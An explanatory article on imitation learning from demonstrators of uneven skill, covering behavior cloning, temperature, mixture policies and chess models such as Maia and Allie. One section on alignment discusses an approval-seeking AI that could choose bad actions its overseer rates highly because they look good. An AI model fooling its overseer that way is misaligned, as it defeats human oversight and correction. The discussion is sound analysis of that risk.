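# Imitation learning from demonstrators of uneven skill and quality

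## What is imitation learning, and how do demonstrators differ?

Imitation learning trains a machine to do a task by having it copy people or programs that already do the task, called demonstrators. It suits tasks that are easier to show than to describe. For example, it is hard to write rules for steering a car from camera images, but a person can drive while a computer records the images and the steering. Some of the earliest imitation learners were driving systems trained this way. Much ordinary machine learning also fits the definition. Paul Christiano noted in *How common is imitation?* (2016) that object recognition systems copy the people who labeled the images and that translation systems copy human translators. A language model, in its first stage of training, copies the people who wrote its training text.

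Real collections of demonstrations rarely come from a single expert who acts correctly, although textbook accounts of imitation learning usually start from that assumption. In *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, Santana (2025) states explicitly that the standard method assumes the demonstrator acts optimally. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) describes expert data as usually scarce and data of mixed quality as plentiful. For example, a chess server stores the games of both beginners and masters, and a robotics team hires whoever can operate the robot.

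### Policies and behavior cloning

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The usual notation is π(a | s), the probability of action a in situation s, and the probabilities for any one situation add up to 1. For example, a chess player's policy in a particular position might be to develop a knight six times out of ten and push a pawn the other four. We can observe only the choices a policy produces, not the policy itself.

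A demonstration records one attempt at the task as a sequence of situations and the action the demonstrator took in each. For training, engineers usually split the demonstrations into situation–action pairs and pool them all. A pair doesn't show who acted or how the attempt ended unless engineers add that information.

Behavior cloning trains a policy on this list by supervised learning, the same technique that trains an image classifier. A neural network with adjustable parameters θ takes in a situation and puts out a probability for each action. Training adjusts θ so as to maximize the total log-probability of the recorded actions:

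maximize over θ: ln π(a₁ | s₁, θ) + ln π(a₂ | s₂, θ) + … + ln π(a_M | s_M, θ)

where M is the number of pairs. The logarithm is there for convenience. The probability of the whole record, with the pairs treated as independent, is a product of M small numbers, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum without moving the maximum. *Control-Aware Command Generation for Asynchronous Control and Action Inference with Vision-Based Policies* (2026) reaches the same objective from another side, by minimizing the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another) between the demonstrator's policy and the copy's.

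Suppose one chess position occurs ten times in the record, and six players chose move A, three chose B and one chose C. A policy that gives these moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% has a total log-probability of about −9.0. A policy that gives A 98% and B and C 1% each does much worse, at about −18.5, because four of the ten players chose moves to which it gives only 1% probability. These totals would be the same even if A lost the queen and C won the game, because the objective has no term for whether an action was good. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained chess models in this way on the moves and results of human games, with no ratings or rewards. They started from the same observation, that the players were trying to win while the model was trained only to match the distribution of what they did. When many people supply the record, a perfectly trained copy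 reproduces the weighted average of their policies.

Actual copies add faults of their own. The causes Santana lists include networks too small to represent what the demonstrator does and records that miss part of the task. A small deviation then leads the copy into a situation that the demonstrators rarely encountered, where it has few examples to follow and deviates further, so errors compound over a long attempt. In one remedy, called DAgger (dataset aggregation), the copy acts, the demonstrator says what the right action would have been in each situation it reached, and the copy is retrained on the answers. This helps with unfamiliar situations but doesn't correct a demonstrator's wrong answers.

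### Sampling, greedy choice and temperature

A trained policy supplies probabilities, and something still has to pick the action. Sampling draws an action at random according to the probabilities, so that an action with a probability of 5% comes up about once in twenty times. Greedy choice always takes the most probable action. Temperature is a setting that moves a policy from one to the other. In its common form it raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At τ = 1 nothing changes, and as τ approaches 0 the most probable action takes everything. (Zhang and colleagues use a slightly different formula in their proofs, with the same limit near 0.)

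The table applies this to an invented chess position with four moves.

| Move | Sampling (temperature 1) | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0.2 | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 68% | 93% | 100% |
| B | 30% | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| C | 15% | 6% | 0.2% | 0% |
| D | 5% | 1% | under 0.1% | 0% |

For instance, a temperature of 0.5 squares each probability, which gives 0.25, 0.09, 0.0225 and 0.0025. These add up to 0.365, so the first probability becomes 0.25 divided by 0.365, or about 68%.

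If A is the best move and D is a blunder that one player in twenty makes, a low temperature improves play. In a position from Zhang and colleagues, lowering the temperature shifted the model's probability toward a rook move that traps the opponent's queen. But the calculation depends only on how popular each move is, so if A is the blunder, the policy in the same table goes from blundering half the time to blundering every time.

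### Reward, return and Elo

Judging whether a copy performs better or worse than the people it copied requires a standard from outside the imitation. The standard is usually a reward, a number for how good the outcome of an action is. The return is the total reward collected in one attempt at the task. In chess, the natural reward is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, given at the end, so a game's return is its result. A robot task might give a reward of 1 for success within a time limit and 0 otherwise. The time limit is then part of the standard, because finishing late gives the same return as failing.

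For the strength of chess players there is a ready-made measure, the Elo rating, a number estimated from results against rated opponents. Only differences between ratings carry information. A lead of D points predicts the stronger player's expected score per game, with a draw counted as half:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A player with a 200-point lead has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 0.76. The conversion table of FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, gives the same figure for leads of 198 to 206 points. Over a hundred games, that could mean 76 wins and 24 losses, or 52 wins and 48 draws. After a game, each player's rating changes in proportion to the difference between their actual and expected scores. FIDE applies a factor of 20 to most established players rated under 2400, so one with a 200-point lead gains 4.8 points for a win and drops 15.2 for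 a loss.

*Transcendence* uses games from the public records of Lichess, a free chess server. Lichess rates players with a related system called Glicko-2, which also tracks how uncertain each rating is. Ratings are comparable only within the pool of players that produced them, so a 1500 rating on Lichess does not represent the same skill as a 1500 rating from FIDE.

### How demonstrators differ

Two players with the same rating can lose games for different reasons, and those reasons matter more than the rating when a model is trained to imitate them. *Learning from errors and failure in educational contexts* summarizes the psychologist James Reason's classification of errors. Slips and lapses are failures to carry out an adequate plan, while mistakes are flaws in the plan itself, which occur because the person lacks some knowledge, holds a misconception or applies a sound rule in the wrong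 place.

Some demonstrator errors are random slips, such as a chess player clicking on the wrong square or a robot operator's thumb jerking the controller. If a thousand players know the right move and fifty of them slip, those fifty will be spread over many wrong moves, and the right move will still be by far the most common. A model trained on these games will make such errors about as often as the players did if it samples its moves from the distribution it learned. If it always picks the most probable move instead, it will avoid nearly all of them.

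Demonstrators also make errors because they lack knowledge. Someone who never learned a particular endgame has to guess, and these guesses scatter as slips do, but they make up a far larger part of the record. If different people know different things, the pool may still contain good examples for most situations, even though no single demonstrator could have supplied them all, but it will have none to copy where everyone lacks the same knowledge.

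A shared misconception is worse for a model that copies human players than ignorance is, because it concentrates their errors. Players who have learned the same false rule choose the same wrong move. That move becomes the most common one, and a greedy model, which picks the most common move, always plays it. Chess offers partial evidence on how much human error is of this kind. In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) used several million recorded games to study positions that computers have solved completely, so that every error is certain. They tried to predict errors from the player's skill, the time available and the difficulty of the position, and difficulty was clearly the best predictor. Errors therefore cluster in particular positions, so many players probably go wrong in the same place. They may not choose the same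 wrong move there, however, and a majority vote fails only if enough of them do.

A demonstrator can be slow without taking a wrong action. In *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) worked with robomimic, a public collection in which six people operated simulated robots by remote control. Robomimic labels two operators Better, two Okay and two Worse, according to experience. On a task of fitting a square nut over a rod, a demonstration from the Worse pair lasted 1.93 times as long as one from the Better pair, and 13 of the Worse pair's 100 demonstrations ran past the benchmark's 25-second limit. Dropped nuts explain only part of the difference. Among attempts that needed a single grasp, the Worse operators still took 1.74 times as long from grasp to finish. Slow demonstrators also get more weight than their number suggests, because behavior cloning trains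 on situation–action pairs and a long demonstration contains more of them. When the Better and Worse operators contributed equal numbers of demonstrations, the Worse operators supplied 66% of the training samples under robomimic's default settings.

Finally, demonstrators may use different methods that are equally good. One driver passes an obstacle on the left and another on the right. A policy that represents both options and picks one will avoid the obstacle. A policy that outputs a single steering angle, trained to minimize the squared distance from the recorded angles, will average the two and drive into the obstacle. Even policies that can represent several options may perform worse when demonstrators use different methods. When Guo and colleagues trained on 40 demonstrations from one of the two Better operators, the odds of success were about 1.8 times as high as with 40 demonstrations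 from both. The most likely explanation is that the two operators did the task differently, but the comparison does not isolate the cause, and two people with the same label may still differ in skill.

Labels and ratings don't separate these differences. A "Worse" operator may be slow, clumsy or misinformed, and a remedy for clumsiness, such as greedy choice, can make the effects of misinformation worse. Filtered cloning, which trains only on the demonstrations judged best, also depends on what the judge measured.

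### Copying an overseer or seeking approval

For AI alignment, the demonstrator of most interest is the human overseer of an AI system. Christiano's essay *Against mimicry*, on Arbital, considers an AI he calls the copycat, which predicts what its user would do in a situation and then does that. Its appeal is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do," so it would not scheme to seize power unless its user would. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) defends a version of this hope, answering six published arguments that a sufficiently advanced imitator of humans would threaten human extinction. Its conclusion is about catastrophe, and an imitator that is safe in that sense can still do its job badly, because it copies the overseer's mistakes as well as their restraint.

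Christiano himself judged the copycat seriously flawed, for a reason beyond the mistakes it inherits. Suppose a person stacks blocks in three seconds and succeeds 95% of the time. A robot needs ten seconds to stack them, but it can knock them over just as the person does. Because the person never stacks slowly, failing is the only human behavior the robot can reproduce. On several natural measures of closeness, its best imitation is therefore to fail every time.

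Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes an alternative, an AI that estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action after thinking it over at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. In chess, it would make the moves that the overseer considers good, even if the overseer would have played different ones. This keeps the AI from copying the overseer's slips, since a person who makes a bad move by accident can usually see that it was bad. It may also fill some gaps in knowledge, because the imagined overseer can have hours, assistants and computers for a decision that the real one would make in seconds. But a misconception that survives all that thinking will still affect the ratings. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* also objects that the AI is limited by the overseer's understanding, because a learned imitation of a human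 supervisor cannot evaluate a plan in terms that the supervisor does not understand.

An AI that seeks the highest approval rating may also find bad actions that the overseer rates highly because they look good. An AI that imitates the overseer mostly avoids this risk because it doesn't search for high ratings, and it makes the overseer's mistakes about as often as the overseer does. In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano therefore recommended approval-seeking for weak reasoners, which are unlikely to fool the user, and imitation for very powerful ones that can reproduce human behavior accurately. He expected practical systems to be very powerful in some respects and below human level in others, so neither recommendation fully fits them.

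## What does a model learn when it copies people of different skill?

A model that copies demonstrators of mixed skill and samples its actions usually performs at their average level. This does not hold when one error spoils a whole task and the model's input does not include its earlier actions, or when training averages the actions themselves.

### The mixture formula

Number the demonstrators 1, 2, 3 and so on, and write πₖ for the policy of demonstrator k. Let P(k | s) be the share of the records of situation s that come from demonstrator k. A perfect copy then has the policy

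π(a | s) = Σₖ P(k | s) πₖ(a | s)

where Σₖ means adding up over all demonstrators. This is the mixture policy.

Behavior cloning scores best when it matches the frequencies of the moves in its training data. Suppose a chess position occurs 100 times in that data, 80 times in a strong player's games and 20 times in a weak player's. If the strong player finds the best move 90% of the time and the weak player 40%, the data contains 72 + 8 = 80 best moves. A perfect copy, meaning one with unlimited data and a network flexible enough to match any set of frequencies, therefore plays the best move 80% of the time.

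In their proofs, Zhang and colleagues gave every demonstrator the same weight in every situation. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lets the weights vary, which is closer to real data because people of different skill get into different situations. In chess, positions where one side has just lost a queen for nothing come mostly from weak players' games, so a model that reaches such a position continues mostly as weak players do. Varying weights can also help the model. Lawyers write more about law than other people do, so a model that copies everyone's writing gives lawyers more weight on legal questions.

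For a single decision, the expected reward is each action's reward times its probability, added up. Because the copy's probabilities are a weighted average, its expected reward is the same weighted average of the demonstrators' rewards. In the chess position, if the best move earns 1 and any other move 0, the strong player earns 0.9, the weak player 0.4 and the copy 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8. In any one situation, then, a sampled copy earns no more than the best demonstrator there and no less than the worst. (Over many situations it can come out ahead of everyone, if the weights favor whoever is better in each.)

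### From one decision to a whole task

Over a long task, a perfect copy does no worse than the demonstrators' average. Each error can lead to a worse situation, but this was also true for the demonstrators, and the copy gets into those situations exactly as often as they did.

This is because the copy and the group begin in the same situations, and the copy takes action a in situation s with probability equal to the share of the group's attempts that took a there. The next situations therefore come up equally often for both, and so do the ones after that. This argument assumes that the copy knows which step it is on. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, proved that it doesn't need to. If a policy chooses actions in proportion to how often the group took them in each situation, its expected number of visits to every situation–action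 pair equals the group's, provided those numbers are finite.

If each visit earns a fixed reward, equal visits mean equal expected returns. Writing J for expected return and wₖ for the share of attempts made by demonstrator k, Hong, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting*, state the result as

J(copy) = Σₖ wₖ J(πₖ)

The weights here are shares of attempts, not training samples. If robomimic's fast and slow operators give the same number of demonstrations, a perfect copy has a return equal to the plain average of the two groups' returns, because the slow operators' extra samples only reproduce the extra time they spend in each situation.

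The result requires that rewards add up step by step and depend only on what the copy can see. It can fail otherwise, as in this example adapted from Laroche and colleagues. A cook always stirs a pot nine times and then stops, and the pot looks the same throughout. Each attempt records nine "stir" actions and one "stop", so a copy that sees only the pot stops with a probability of 10% at every step. It stirs nine times on average, as the cook does, so the two would score the same if each stir earned a point. But if an attempt fails when it takes more than 15 steps, the cook never fails, while the copy fails in 0.9¹⁵, or 21%, of its attempts.

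A similar problem arises when the demonstrator knows something the model doesn't. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a puzzle in which one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. If the record leaves out what the expert knew, it shows each box opened half the time, and a model that copies those frequencies finds the prize only half the time.

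### A form with ten fields

Suppose two people fill in copies of a form with ten yes-or-no fields, and one wrong answer makes a form worthless. The careful person gets 1% of fields wrong, the careless person gets 20% wrong, and each fills in half of the forms. Errors are independent from field to field. The careful person gets a whole form right with probability 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%, and the careless person with probability 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7%. On average, 50.6% of the forms are right.

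A copy that cannot see its earlier answers errs in 10.5% of fields, halfway between the two people's error rates, and gets only 0.895¹⁰, or 33.0%, of its forms entirely right. The copy and the group both average 1.05 errors per form, so both would score 8.95 if every correct field earned a point. The copy gets fewer whole forms right because it spreads its errors more evenly. The careless person's errors are concentrated in the same forms, and a second error in a form that is already wrong does not reduce the number of correct forms.

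The same spreading helps when one success is enough. If two people had a 1% and a 20% chance of success on each of ten tries and needed to succeed only once, they would do so 49.4% of the time on average, while a copy without memory would do so 67.0% of the time.

A copy that can see its earlier answers avoids the loss on the form, because it learns how people continue after every possible beginning. Multiplying its probabilities across all the fields gives each completed form the same probability it had in the group. Half of its forms are like the careful person's and half are like the careless person's, and it gets 50.6% right. With a full memory, the averaging result holds for any way of scoring, including time limits, as long as the demonstrators saw nothing that the copy cannot see.

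Long histories rarely repeat. Zhang and colleagues note that a collection of chess games is very unlikely to cover the possible positions after about move 15, so a model that copies the players has to generalize from similar games instead of counting what people did in identical ones.

These copies all sample their answers. A greedy copy instead gives the more common answer in every field. Since 89.5% of the recorded answers are right, it never errs and outperforms even the careful person. But if one field has a confusingly worded question that both people get wrong 60% of the time, the greedy copy gets that field wrong on every form and so never succeeds.

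| Who fills in the form | Ordinary form | Form with one confusing field |
|---|---|---|
| Careful person | 90.4% | 36.5% |
| Careless person | 10.7% | 5.4% |
| Average of the two | 50.6% | 21.0% |
| Copy without memory, sampling | 33.0% | 14.7% |
| Copy with memory, sampling | 50.6% | 21.0% |
| Copy without memory, temperature 0.5 | 87.2% | 27.2% |
| Greedy copy | 100% | 0% |

A temperature of 0.5 improves on sampling for both forms. On the second form, it causes the copy to make more errors in the confusing field but removes a larger number from the other nine. The best temperature therefore depends on how many errors are shared, which someone with only the record of answers may not know.

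### Averaging the actions themselves

The mixture policy averages the demonstrators' action probabilities, whereas training a single-output policy with squared error averages the actions themselves, as with the drivers who passed an obstacle on different sides.

Suppose half the drivers approaching a tree steer 20 degrees left (−20) and half steer 20 degrees right (+20). If the copy steers at angle c, its average squared error is

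½(c + 20)² + ½(c − 20)² = c² + 400

Suppose half the demonstrators steer 20 degrees left to avoid a tree and half steer 20 degrees right. A model that learns a single steering angle by minimizing average squared error will drive straight into the tree, because going straight has an error of 400, while steering 20 degrees to either side, which is safe, has an error of 800. A model of this kind can therefore do worse than the worst demonstrator it copied, since all of them avoided the tree.

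More data doesn't help, because the problem is the kind of policy. As *Behavior Transformers* (2022) explains, minimizing squared error is the same as maximizing log-probability while assuming that the actions in each situation form a single bell curve. When the actions form two separate clusters, the best single bell curve peaks between them.

Robots do fail in this way. In *Manipulate by Seeing* (2023), a robot had to push a block to a target without disturbing an obstacle in the middle. Half of the 100 demonstrations went left and half went right, and the robot trained on squared error pushed the block straight ahead. *Controlling Steering with Energy-Based Models* (2023) reports a milder case from real roads. At three places where a side road branched off, a policy trained on squared error swerved toward the side road on eight of nine passes, compared with three of nine for a policy that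 could represent several options. The sample is small, and the second policy did not need fewer human interventions over the whole drive, probably because such places made up little of the route.

Several kinds of policy can keep the options, or modes, apart:

- A classifier divides the steering range into intervals and predicts a probability for each.
- A mixture density network outputs several bell curves, each with its own weight, and samples from one of them.
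- A latent-variable policy takes an extra random input, and learns in training to let some values of it stand for "left" and others for "right."
- A diffusion or flow policy starts from random noise and turns it into an action in small steps, so that some noise ends up as a left turn and some as a right turn.

These methods can still fail. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, showed that a latent-variable policy falls back to averaging if training penalizes the extra input too heavily for carrying information about the action. They judged that the default penalty in ACT, a common method for robots, is heavy enough to make this likely. Unless a diffusion or flow policy switches very sharply from "left" to "right," it turns some of the noise between them into actions that lead into the tree. On simulated navigation tasks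 with 16 possible routes, the policies that could represent several modes found nearly all the routes but succeeded in only 37% to 52% of attempts. The squared-error policy never succeeded on any of the four navigation tasks.

However, a policy can succeed without learning every method in the demonstrations. Datres and colleagues also had a surgical robot grasp tissue in either of two ways. The policy trained with squared error averaged the two and never succeeded, while a policy that had learned only one succeeded 85% of the time.

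It is less clear how often this averaging problem matters in practice. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) compared squared-error policies with flow policies on 28 robot benchmarks, using the same network designs for both. The two did about equally well on most tasks, and the flow policies were ahead mainly on a few that required high precision. On three tasks, the researchers also replaced the flow policy's sampled action with the average of 64 samples. Success fell by only two to four percentage points, which would be very unlikely if half the samples had gone left and half right. The likely reason is that demonstrators seldom split between distinct actions in such benchmarks. Datres and colleagues estimated an average of only 1.0 to 1.2 modes per situation in five standard simulation benchmarks. Averaging still fails badly where demonstrators do split, and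 large datasets from real robots may contain more of these situations, a question Datres and colleagues left open.

A policy that represents left and right as separate modes can still choose left at one moment and right at the next. The same inconsistency hurt the memoryless copy on the form. In urban driving without a planned route, *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) found that a basic diffusion policy could represent both left and right turns but was sometimes inconsistent. Many robot policies therefore predict a short series of actions at once, and others take recent observations as input.

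### Inferring the demonstrator from the context

When a copy can see what has happened so far, the weights in the mixture formula depend on it. By Bayes' rule, the weight of each demonstrator is proportional to

P(k) × πₖ(a₁ | s₁) × πₖ(a₂ | s₂) × …

where P(k) is the demonstrator's weight at the start and the other factors are the probabilities that this demonstrator would have taken the actions so far. On the ten-field form, the careful and careless persons start with equal weights. After one wrong answer, the careless person's weight is 0.20/(0.20 + 0.01), or 95%, and the chance of an error in the next field goes from 10.5% to 19.1%. After nine right answers, the careful person's weight is 87% and the chance of an error is down to 3.4%.

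The model learns this inference without anyone programming it or labeling the demonstrators, because errors cluster in the record and a model that predicts the record well has to reflect the clustering. After a first error, the model continues as a careless person would, whether it sampled that error by chance or a user supplied a form that already contained it.

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that language models do something similar. From the text so far they infer properties of the person likely to have written it, such as beliefs and goals, and these affect what they write next. (Code models, for instance, write more bugs after buggy code.)

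The most direct evidence that a model infers skill comes from chess. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a model on the text of 16 million Lichess games. A simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity could tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy. The same method reached 69.3% on an untrained network.

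Karvonen then had the model play against the lowest level of the chess program Stockfish. It won 69.6% of games from the normal starting position, but only 16.7% of games that began with 20 random moves. One explanation is that random moves look like those of very weak players, so the model played weakly too. Another is that the positions were unfamiliar. To separate the two, Karvonen computed the average difference in the model's internal activity between games of strong and weak players, and added this difference to its activity during play. The win rate rose to 43.2% after random moves, but only to 72.3% in normal games. The model could evidently play the randomized positions better than it had, so imitation of weak players explains a good part of the drop. Unfamiliar positions may explain the rest.

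Treating one's own actions as evidence can also produce false beliefs about the world. In the puzzle with the prize and the frog, the expert's choice of a box reveals where the prize is. A copy that picks a box at random and then applies what it learned will predict with certainty that the prize is inside, whichever box it picked. Ortega and colleagues show that the copy should update on what it observes but not treat its own choices as evidence of anything that came before them. But a copy that followed this rule on the form would give both persons equal weight in every field and get 33.0% of forms right again. Inference from its own answers is harmless on the form because the two persons differ only in how they behave, but it misleads when they also differ in what they know.

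Language models often make more mistakes after earlier ones, although inferring low skill from those mistakes is only one possible cause. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) asked models to keep a running total, looking up one number in a list each turn and adding it. They replaced some of a model's earlier answers with wrong ones and measured how often it got the 100th addition right, without penalizing it for starting from a wrong total. Accuracy fell as they inserted more wrong answers. Even very large models, which were nearly perfect with a correct history, got worse with a faulty one. A model can even go wrong on questions that it normally answers reliably. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), the accuracy of the small model Gemma 2 9B on a problem after ten earlier errors was unrelated to its accuracy on the same problem without them.

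In experiments by Sinha and colleagues, models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering were unaffected by their earlier mistakes, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This training rewards correct answers, which may weaken a model's tendency to match the quality of the answers already in its context. These models also didn't refer to their earlier answers when they reasoned.

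Reasoning gives models less protection against errors in their context when problems are harder. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 reasoning models incorrect draft solutions and told them to check each draft before solving the problem. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 percentage points. On one set of competition problems, a single wrong draft lowered accuracy from 52% to 19% for the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B and from 88% to 82% for the stronger GPT-5. Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not remove the effect.

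Cheng and colleagues also tested models on a puzzle in which the player must combine four numbers to make 24. After seeing a wrong draft, the models wrote solutions closer in structure to that draft than the solutions they found on their own, which suggests that they were reusing its steps. If a model had inferred only that the draft's author was less able, it would make more errors, but there would be no particular reason to expect it to repeat that author's steps.

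## Does a chess model trained on players of one level play at that level?

A model that copies its players perfectly and samples its moves plays as well as they do on average, so if they are all rated close to 1500, it should play at about 1500. Chess models trained on beginners and club players come close to this. Models trained on very strong players fall a few hundred points short, and in the largest test against people, closing the gap required search, the explicit calculation of possible continuations.

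### Predicting the moves of one level

Maia, a set of nine neural networks, was the first attempt to copy chess players one skill level at a time. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) took Lichess games between players of nearly equal rating and sorted them into bands 100 points wide, from 1100–1199 up to 1900–1999. They trained one network per band, each on 12 million games. The networks' design came from Leela, an open-source chess program that learns by playing against itself, but they were trained to predict the move a person had played rather than the move most likely to win.

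The test measured how often a network's most probable move matched the one the human player chose. It used 10,000 games from each rating band, excluding the first few moves, which many players know by heart, and moves made with under 30 seconds on the clock. The Maia networks matched between 46% and 53% of the moves. No model could get close to 100%, because players of the same rating choose different moves in the same position.

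Each network best predicted the moves of players near the level it was trained on. Maia 1900, trained on the 1900–1999 band, matched 52.9% of the moves in that band but only 46% in the 1100 band. Limiting how far ahead a strong engine looks, the usual way to produce a weaker opponent, makes the engine lose more games but doesn't make its moves resemble a weak person's. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tried 15 limited versions of Stockfish, the strongest engine of the time. These matched 33% to 41% of human moves, and all of them predicted 1900-rated players better than 1100-rated players.

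Most of the networks were best at predicting players rated slightly above the band they were trained on. Maia 1100 was most accurate on players in the 1200s, and Maia 1500 on players in the 1700s. A likely reason is that the test used each network's most probable move. That is roughly the most popular move in the band, and somewhat better players choose it more often than players in the band do. The levels also overlap considerably, with Maia 1100 and Maia 1900 picking the same move in 65% of the test positions.

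The networks could also predict some blunders. According to CSSLab (2020), the University of Toronto laboratory that maintains Maia, when a person made a terrible mistake, such as leaving the queen to be captured, Maia's top choice was that exact mistake more than 25% of the time. CSSLab found this surprising, because weak play might have consisted of good moves interrupted by random blunders, which no model could predict. The result is also evidence that players of the same level share some of their errors, because Maia's top choice is the move it estimates to be most common at that level. The other blunders either varied from player to player or followed patterns the network had not learned.

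The later versions replaced separate networks with skill conditioning, in which the player's rating is an input. *Maia-2* (2024) describes a single network that receives the ratings of both players. It predicted human moves better than the separate networks across most of the range from good moves to serious errors. Maia-3, which Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, introduced, represents a rating as a point on a line between two learned lists of numbers, one for a rating of 0 and one for a rating of 5000:

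e(k) = γ · e(weak) + (1 − γ) · e(strong), with γ = (5000 − k)/5000

For a rating k of 1500, γ is 0.7, so the input is 70% "weak" and 30% "strong". (The network design has the name Chessformer. The ChessFormer models in *Transcendence* are a different project.)

On a common test set of 884,049 positions, Maia-3 matched 57.1% of human moves, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2 and 51.6% for the original networks. Part of the gain came from giving Maia-3 the seven previous positions as well as the current one, which is all Maia-2 receives. Maia-3's accuracy fell substantially without the earlier positions. The project's website, Maia Chess, now offers any level from 600 to 2600.

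### The ratings of the Maia bots

A chess model can predict the moves of players at a given level without playing at that level. Three of the original networks play on Lichess as bots, and their ratings do not match those of the players they were trained on.

The bot maia1, which runs the network trained on players rated in the 1100s, had a Lichess blitz rating (3 to 8 minutes per player) of 1432 in May 2024 and 1459 in June 2024, more than 300 points above the bottom of its training band. Its ratings in other formats were higher still, at 1513 in rapid and 1582 in classical, the slowest format, in May, and 1588 in bullet, with about a minute per player, in June. The bot maia9, which runs the network trained on players rated in the 1900s, had a blitz rating of 1644 in June 2024 and 1686 in April 2026, more than 200 points below the bottom of its band.

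The two groups of training players were 800 rating points apart, but in June 2024 the two bots were only 185 points apart in blitz. Under the Elo formula, an 800-point lead gives an expected score of 0.99 per game, and a 185-point lead gives 0.74.

In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues explain maia1's play by comparing Maia 1100 to a committee of 1100-rated players rather than a single one. Each member makes odd mistakes of their own, but these mostly disappear when the committee plays its most popular move, which is known as greedy choice. CSSLab's *maia-chess*, the page that distributes the networks, notes that they always play the same move in the same position. A committee still repeats the mistakes its members share, and in one example the networks up to a level of about 1500 kept choosing a tempting but wrong pawn move.

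The committee explanation implies that every Maia network should play above its band, and Maia's developers say they all do. The blitz rating of maia9 contradicts this, for several possible reasons.

One possible explanation for maia9's deficit is that Lichess ratings have shifted since the training games, which date from 2017 to 2019. In a forum thread, *Why is there rating deflation on Lichess*, a user observed that all three Maia bots had lost more than 100 points in three years. The user took the bots as a fixed standard and concluded that ratings in general had fallen. If so, a player rated 1900 in 2019 would be rated lower today at the same skill, which could explain about 100 points of the deficit. But the bots would also have lost points if people had learned how to beat them.

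Someone who finds a winning sequence against a bot that always gives the same replies can play it again, which is harder to do against a person. The makers added opening books (collections of prepared first moves) to vary the games, but these don't help after the opening. People also choose to play a bot, and may do so to look for weaknesses or try out openings. However, maia1 is predictable too and is still rated far above its band, so predictability can't be the whole explanation unless stronger players exploit it much more.

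A bot's ratings in different formats also don't show how its strength depends on time, because each format has its own pool of players and the ratings can't be compared. For example, maia1's classical rating was higher than its blitz rating, even though the networks don't calculate and extra time should help only their human opponents.

The third possibility is that strong players do something that the network failed to learn. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) ran a more controlled test in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, a study of another chess model, Allie. They had the Maia networks play people on Lichess, each time choosing the network closest to the opponent's rating. Against 1100-rated players, the Maia networks performed at 1251, which is above their level but by much less than maia1's rating suggests. They were roughly evenly matched with players rated below 2100, and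 the clear failures came against much stronger opponents. The low rating of maia9 is therefore probably due more to the bot's circumstances than to a failure to copy 1900-rated players.

### Allie's games against people

Allie works like a language model, with chess moves in place of words. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues trained it entirely on human games, using 91 million blitz games from Lichess chosen so that all levels were about equally common. It receives both players' ratings and all the moves so far, and estimates the probability of each possible next move, how long a person would think about the move, and who will win.

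In the study, 2,412 people played 7,483 blitz games against five systems. The table gives each system's performance rating, the playing strength implied by its results against a group of opponents. The average error is the gap between the system's performance rating and its opponents' ratings, averaged over groups of players that each span 200 rating points.

| System | Performance against 1100-rated players | Performance against 2500-rated players | Average error |
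|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, network closest to the opponent's level | 1251 | 2138 | 146 |
| Allie, sampling at the opponent's level | 1134 | 2136 | 127 |
| Allie, greedy choice at level 2500 | 1799 | 2260 | 328 |
| Allie, same amount of search for every move | 1180 | 2318 | 80 |
| Allie, more search where people think longer | 1196 | 2528 | 49 |

When Allie sampled moves at the level of 1100-rated opponents, it performed only 34 rating points above them, close to what the averaging result predicts. Against 2500-rated opponents, it performed 364 rating points below them. That gap corresponds to scoring about 11 points from 100 games, whereas a perfect copy of 2500-rated players would score 50.

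When Allie was set to 2500 and always played its most probable move, it performed at 2260 against 2500-rated players, 124 points better than with sampling. About a third of the 364-point shortfall under sampling therefore came from unlikely moves that sampling occasionally picked. The remaining 240 points came from positions in which Allie's most probable move for a 2500-rated player was not good enough.

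Performance ratings are less reliable when the two sides are far apart in strength. The greedy version was always set to 2500, but it performed at 1799 against weak players and 2260 against strong ones. Allie also takes the opponent's rating as an input and may play somewhat differently because of it, but the measure itself probably causes much of this difference. A rating of 1799 against 1100-rated players already means a score of about 98%, so even a few lost games lower it a lot. Similarly, a few careless losses by 2500-rated players raise the rating of a much weaker system. The 2136 for sampling is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

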